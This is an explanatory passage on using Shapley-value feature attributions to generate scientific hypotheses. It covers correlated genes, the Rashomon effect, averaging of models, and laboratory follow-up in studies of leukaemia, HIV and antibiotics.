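Reviews of studies using other methods suggest that the habit of treating results as causal began before SHAP and extends beyond it. *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* (2025) examined 40 articles on tuberculosis. Only 6 clearly set out to study causes, but 20 discussed their results as if they had found some. Calvin Isch and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania classified 194,631 social science articles that used data from a single point in time. According to the news site Silicon Canals, 46.3 per cent used causal language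 in the title or abstract, and the share rose from about 20 per cent in 2000 to over 60 per cent in 2024. The study's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), also describes an experiment with 1,105 people, who often took such wording as a sign of causal evidence.

Neither review covered SHAP specifically, so they give only a background rate. But they suggest that a caveat near the end of a paper won't undo a causal claim in its title.

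### Attributions as a source of hypotheses

Most of these critics still see a use for attributions in research. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should use attributions to propose hypotheses and then test them with more rigorous methods. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* (2026) defends machine learning as a tool for exploring medical data but warns that researchers often mistake important features for causes of disease. A systematic review in *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes work that uses explanations to pick out experiments worth doing.

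The defence is strongest when there are far more candidates than anyone could test. For a cancer researcher with 1,000 genes to choose from, a gene that carries information about a drug response is usually a better starting point than one chosen at random. Chen and colleagues prefer conditional scores for this purpose because these scores spread credit over related genes. A model may use only one gene from a related group, and that gene may not be the one that matters. Some of the others will be false leads, but the researcher can discard those later, whereas a gene left off the list may never be tested.

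A high score is a less reliable guide to what the experiment will find. In the hospital's data, the conditional score would make intensive treatment look dangerous. Wang and colleagues used 81 simulated datasets to test how often SHAP and LIME recover the true direction and relative strength of effects. The explanations often looked reasonable on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well, mainly because features were correlated. The researchers also found that disagreement between the explanations of several equally accurate models was a useful warning sign. But this check can't reveal a hidden common cause, because good models trained on data from any one of the three stories would have similar explanations.

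A researcher can make a score more useful by stating what each possible explanation of the correlation predicts. If $A$ causes $X_1$, raising $A$ by one unit should raise $Y$ by 1.2 on average. Under the other two explanations, raising $A$ should not change $Y$.

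## From a ranked list to a tested discovery

A model can rank thousands of genes in an afternoon, but a laboratory can test only a few of them. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) put the cost of experiments on a gene's role in HIV at tens of thousands of dollars per donor. A ranking is useful for choosing which genes to test if those near the top turn out to matter more often than genes picked at random.

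### Forty planted genes

To measure that, Chen and colleagues needed data in which they knew the right answer. They took real measurements of gene expression (how active each gene is) from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response for each patient by adding up the expression of those 40 genes and some random noise.

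They trained a Lasso on these data. A Lasso is a linear model whose training penalises the total size of its weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. They ranked the genes by average absolute Shapley value, once with marginal and once with conditional removal, and counted how many of the 40 planted genes appeared up to each position in each ranking. A random order would have four in the first hundred, on average. Both rankings did better than that, and the conditional one did better than the marginal one.

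The Lasso's treatment of related genes explains the difference. Suppose gene B is a copy of gene A, and the response rises by 2 for every unit of A. These three models make identical predictions:

| Weights for A and B | Sum of sizes | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 |

The Lasso penalises only the sum of the coefficient sizes, so the penalty is the same for all three. When the genes are near copies, chance variation in the data determines which one it keeps. If it keeps B, marginal removal gives A, the gene that drives the response, a score of zero and puts it at the bottom of the list. Conditional removal gives A and B similar scores whichever one the model keeps.

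Changing the model from a Lasso to an Elastic Net has a similar effect. An Elastic Net also penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it tends to split the weight equally between the two genes, 1 and 1, and even marginal removal then gives both genes credit. In the leukaemia data, marginal scores from an Elastic Net recovered more planted genes than marginal scores from a Lasso, and about as many as conditional scores from a Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Chen and colleagues therefore favour the Elastic Net for this task, but they leave open what works best for nonlinear models.

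The task is easier than real biology because the answer was planted. The response was a plain sum, which suits a linear model. Every cause was among the measured genes, and no hidden factor or reverse effect could link a gene to the response. A gene could therefore be associated with the response only by being one of the 40, by being related to one of them, or by chance. The experiment is good evidence of how well the rankings work when genes are correlated, but it doesn't show what share of top-ranked genes would affect the response to a real drug.

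### Breast cancer without an answer key

Covert and colleagues used real outcomes. They trained a model to predict the molecular subtype of tumours from 510 breast cancer patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. Because there were few patients, they used a random subset of 100 genes and a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They then divided the model's performance over the whole dataset among the genes, using many combinations of removal rule and summary.

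They had no list of true genes to check against, so they scored each ranking by how useful it was for prediction. They trained new models on the top gene, the top two, and so on up to the top 20, and averaged the errors. Shapley values with a surrogate model, which is close to conditional SAGE, did best overall. Filling in withheld genes with values drawn uniformly from their range did consistently badly. Scoring each gene on its own also did consistently badly, possibly because it ignores how genes work in combination.

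This test measures something different from Chen and colleagues' count. If the second gene on a list is a near copy of the first, it adds almost nothing to the prediction, and the list scores worse than one with a less redundant gene in second place. That scoring would suit a hospital that wants a cheap diagnostic panel, but a biologist looking for causes might want to test both genes.

Most of the methods ranked the gene ESR1 first. ESR1 carries the instructions for the oestrogen receptor, which doctors already test for when they classify breast tumours. Finding it is therefore a useful check rather than a discovery, because a ranking of subtype genes that missed ESR1 would be suspect. Since most methods found it, the result does little to help distinguish good methods from bad ones.

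Covert and colleagues also searched the literature for the top genes in their best-performing ranking. They found reported links with breast cancer for CCNB2 and TXNL4B, and with other cancers for DDC and GSS. They did not count such matches when comparing methods because they considered it too ambiguous whether the literature confirms an association. Much-studied genes tend to have more reported links, so even a random list would produce some matches. A gene with no published link may be a mistake or a new discovery. The matches would be more persuasive if an equally thorough search for the lowest-ranked genes had found fewer.

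### Equally good models, different rankings

The Lasso's choice between A and B is one case of a wider problem. Many models can fit the same data about equally well while relying on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning closely correlated. A ranking is faithful if it matches how much the model relies on each feature, stable if it doesn't change when the model is retrained, and complete if it orders every pair of features without ties. The proof compares two good models, one that relies more on feature A and one that relies more on feature B, which is collinear with A. A faithful and complete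 ranking has to put A above B for the first model and B above A for the second, so it isn't stable.

They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, which they regard as a low estimate because their survey could easily miss moderate instability. They also give a formula for how often a pair of features changes places. Let $\mu$ be the average difference between the two features' scores over many retrained models, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference. If the differences are roughly normal, the share of models that reverse the order is

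$$\text{flip rate} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose gene A scores 0.02 more than gene B on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The ratio is 0.5, so about 31 per cent of single models will put B first. Averaging the scores over 25 models divides the standard deviation by five, and the flip rate falls to 0.6 per cent. If the true difference is zero, averaging never settles the order, and the researcher should report a tie.

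Conditional removal reduces this problem, because two models with the same outputs get the same conditional scores. But good models usually differ a little in their outputs. When two genes should have equal scores, a tiny difference in outputs can rank either one first, and Caraker and colleagues show that their result also applies to conditional scores in such cases.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), which presents an algorithm that lists near-optimal decision trees, gives a sense of how far a single model can stray. One experiment ranked features by the effect of leaving each one out, and compared the ranking from the best tree, or the best 100, with the ranking from about 10,000 good trees. The measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites:

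| Dataset | Best tree only | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Banknote | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Anneal | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Bank | −0.22 | 0.64 |

For the bank data, the best tree ranked more pairs of features in the opposite order from the large set than in the same order.

### Averaging a hundred models

Janizek, Dincer and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response*, found that choosing the most accurate of several competing models and explaining it doesn't work well. They built 240 datasets with known answers, some from artificial features and some from real leukaemia gene expression, with outcomes that ranged from simple sums to complicated interactions. All five ranking methods they tried found every true feature when the features were independent and the outcome was a simple sum, but tended to do poorly when the features were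 as closely related as real genes.

They then trained 20 linear models, 20 neural networks and 20 gradient-boosted tree models on resampled versions of the same data. Across all 60 models, those with lower prediction error tended to recover the true features better, with correlations between error and recovery of −0.77 and −0.82 on two datasets. Within each type of model, however, they found no significant relationship. Accuracy can therefore help a researcher choose between trees and neural networks, but it is little help in choosing among tree models.

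On the hardest datasets, explaining the average of 20 models found more of the true features and gave more consistent results. The additivity axiom makes the calculation easy, since the averaged model's Shapley values are the averages of the individual models' Shapley values, provided all the models are explained with the same removal rule. The axiom may also explain why averaging weakens false leads. If one model gives an irrelevant gene +0.2 for a patient and another gives it −0.2, the averaged model gives it zero. A researcher who takes absolute values before averaging would get 0.2 instead.

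Janizek and colleagues applied the method to cancer cells from 285 leukaemia patients. Laboratories had measured how the cells responded to 131 pairs of drugs, and the researchers wanted to find which genes are associated with synergy, where two drugs together do more than their separate effects would predict. They averaged 100 gradient-boosted tree models that used the expression of 15,377 genes. Many of the top genes had known links to how blood cells mature, including MEIS1, whose expression had the second-strongest positive relationship with its own attributions.

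To follow up this pattern, the researchers used a separate dataset of sorted blood cells to define profiles of mature and immature cells, then compared those profiles with the drug results. Many pairs that included the drug venetoclax had more synergy in cancers with more mature cells. For one such pair, venetoclax and ruxolitinib, several other studies had recently shown in experiments that ruxolitinib can overcome these cells' resistance to venetoclax. Those experiments support the finding independently of the model, but only for one pair. The comparison with sorted cells is weaker support because the drug measurements still came from the same patients.

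Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the models share. Janizek and colleagues computed the leukaemia scores with the form of TreeSHAP that uses each tree's structure, which only approximates conditional removal. Averaging a hundred trees reduces some of the error from individual trees' structures, but not any bias that the approximation introduces in all of them. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) raises the further objection that many different ensembles may also fit equally well, so the disagreement between models may just recur between ensembles.

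### Looking at every good model

A researcher can report how a feature's importance varies across all the good models instead of averaging it. Ewald and colleagues describe several methods for doing this. The simplest is to report the feature's lowest and highest importance among those models.

Donnelly and colleagues found that even this range can depend heavily on the sample. They drew 500 resamples from a dataset of 124 records and listed all the good decision trees for each. The number of good trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good trees did not rely on it. In another, its importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good tree seemed to rely on it.

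Their own method combines the resamples. If $R_b$ is the set of good models for resample $b$, and $\phi_j(f)$ is the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, the estimated probability that the feature matters is

$$P(\text{importance} > 0) = \frac1B \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\text{number of models in } R_b \text{ with } \phi_j(f) > 0}{\text{number of models in } R_b}$$

The method gives each of the $B$ resamples equal weight, regardless of how many good models it has. It works with any bounded importance measure, including Shapley-based ones, but only for model types, such as small decision trees, where a computer can list the good models.

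They used it to look for genes associated with high levels of HIV activity in infected human cells. From data on 74,031 cells, they took 14,614, half with high activity and half with low. Over 738 resamples, the gene LINC00486 came first, with a probability of 78.4 per cent. Nobody had published a link between this gene and HIV. The older method, which reports only the range, was inconclusive because the range for LINC00486 included zero in 96.2 per cent of the resamples.

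LINC00486 could plausibly affect HIV because it can activate NF-κB, a protein complex known to regulate the virus. Three other genes on the list already had known connections with HIV. But LINC00486's effect on HIV remains a hypothesis, and the 78.4 per cent is not the probability that the effect is real. All the cells came from two donors, so resampling them gives little evidence about how other people's cells would behave. The researchers had also narrowed the data to the 100 variables that individually best separated high from low activity, which can discard genes that matter only in combination.

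### An antibiotic found by pruning molecules

The best-known example of a discovery that went on to laboratory tests comes from chemistry. In 2023 Felix Wong and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a new class of antibiotics found with the help of explainable deep learning. According to MIT News, they first tested about 39,000 compounds against MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics. They then trained a model on the results to estimate the probability that a new molecule would work.

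To explain a prediction, they removed atoms and bonds from the molecule and ran the model on what was left. A molecule has too many possible fragments to try them all, so they used Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that tries sequences of deletions and focuses on the promising ones. The result is a small substructure that the model still predicts is likely to kill bacteria. This is a removal-based explanation, but it selects a set of features instead of giving each one a Shapley value. The case supports using explanations to guide experiments, but it doesn't favour marginal or conditional averaging because the method uses neither.

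Wong told MDedge, a medical news site, that the method can pinpoint which substructure is "causative instead of just correlated" with antibiotic activity. The search alone can show only which substructure causes the model's prediction. A substructure might get a high rating because, in the training data, it tends to occur alongside the part of the molecule responsible for the activity.

The team bought and tested about 280 compounds, and two from the same structural class stood out. In mice with MRSA infections, each reduced the number of bacteria about tenfold. These tests established that the compounds work, which analyzing the model could not have done. They didn't measure how much the explanations helped find them, since that would require a comparison with compounds chosen by predicted activity alone.

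The training data also gave Wong and colleagues an advantage over the leukaemia researchers, because each record came from an experiment in which someone had added a compound to bacteria and observed the effect. Nobody had set the leukaemia patients' gene levels, so a hidden factor could have influenced both those levels and the patients' response to drugs.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes a more recent leukaemia study that also tested an AI system's suggestions in the laboratory, though the suggestions did not come from attributions. Researchers asked Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses, for drug combinations against acute myeloid leukaemia and tested seven of them in two cancer cell lines. The drugs mostly reinforced each other in one line, but in the other, which carries a mutation in the gene TP53, they reinforced each other in some combinations and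 interfered in others. If the researchers had tested only the first line, they could have greatly overstated how generally the combinations work.

### From the ranking to a claim

If a gene comes near the top of a leukaemia ranking, the researcher should refit the model, perhaps 25 times, before spending money on the gene. Each refit should use a new resample of the patients and a new random seed, because changing only the seed leaves out the uncertainty about which patients happened to be in the study. Caraker and colleagues suggest testing whether the average difference between two features is large compared with its standard error. In the example with a difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the ratio is 1.1 with five models, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for separating the genes, and 2.5 with 25 models. Genes that the test can't separate belong on the list as a group.

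Refitting reuses the same patients, so the next step is to test the association on new data, preferably from another hospital. The researcher should write down the gene, the direction of the association and the method of analysis beforehand. Otherwise it is too easy to count a different gene from the same pathway as a success.

Even an association that replicates may be an artefact. Suppose two laboratories processed the samples, and one of them handled most of the patients who responded to the drug. Any gene that the two laboratories' machines measure differently will predict the response, and it will do so again in new data from the same laboratories. The researcher can add the laboratory as an extra column and calculate its conditional score, as an auditor does with a protected attribute. If the score is well above the level for shuffled data, the next step is to check whether the gene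 still predicts the response within each laboratory. Mixed tissue can also produce artefacts. Janizek and colleagues note that their samples were whole tumours, not purified cells, so a gene's apparent activity may partly reflect which types of cell a sample contained.

The last step is to intervene, for example by switching the gene off in leukaemia cells and comparing their drug response with that of unaltered cells. The experiment has to test the specific claim being made. Janizek and colleagues ranked genes by overall size of attribution, and the gene for the signalling protein IL-4 came first and STAT6 came 31st. An earlier gene-editing experiment had shown that IL-4 kills leukaemia cells through STAT6. That result is evidence that both genes matter in this cancer, but not that either one changes how two drugs work together.

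Closely related genes also make the experiment harder, because if changing one gene shifts the other, it takes more data to tell which has the larger effect. Under Caraker and colleagues' assumptions, the minimum number of samples grows with $1/(1-\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation that remains after the intervention. At a correlation of 0.9, the minimum is 100 times what it would be if the intervention changed only one of the genes.

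The researcher can also test the ranking by including some randomly chosen genes in the same experiment, without telling the laboratory staff which are which. If 6 of 20 top-ranked genes change the drug response and only 1 of 20 random genes does, the ranking probably helped. If 5 of the random genes also change it, some of the effects may still be real, but the researcher could have found nearly as many by picking genes at random.
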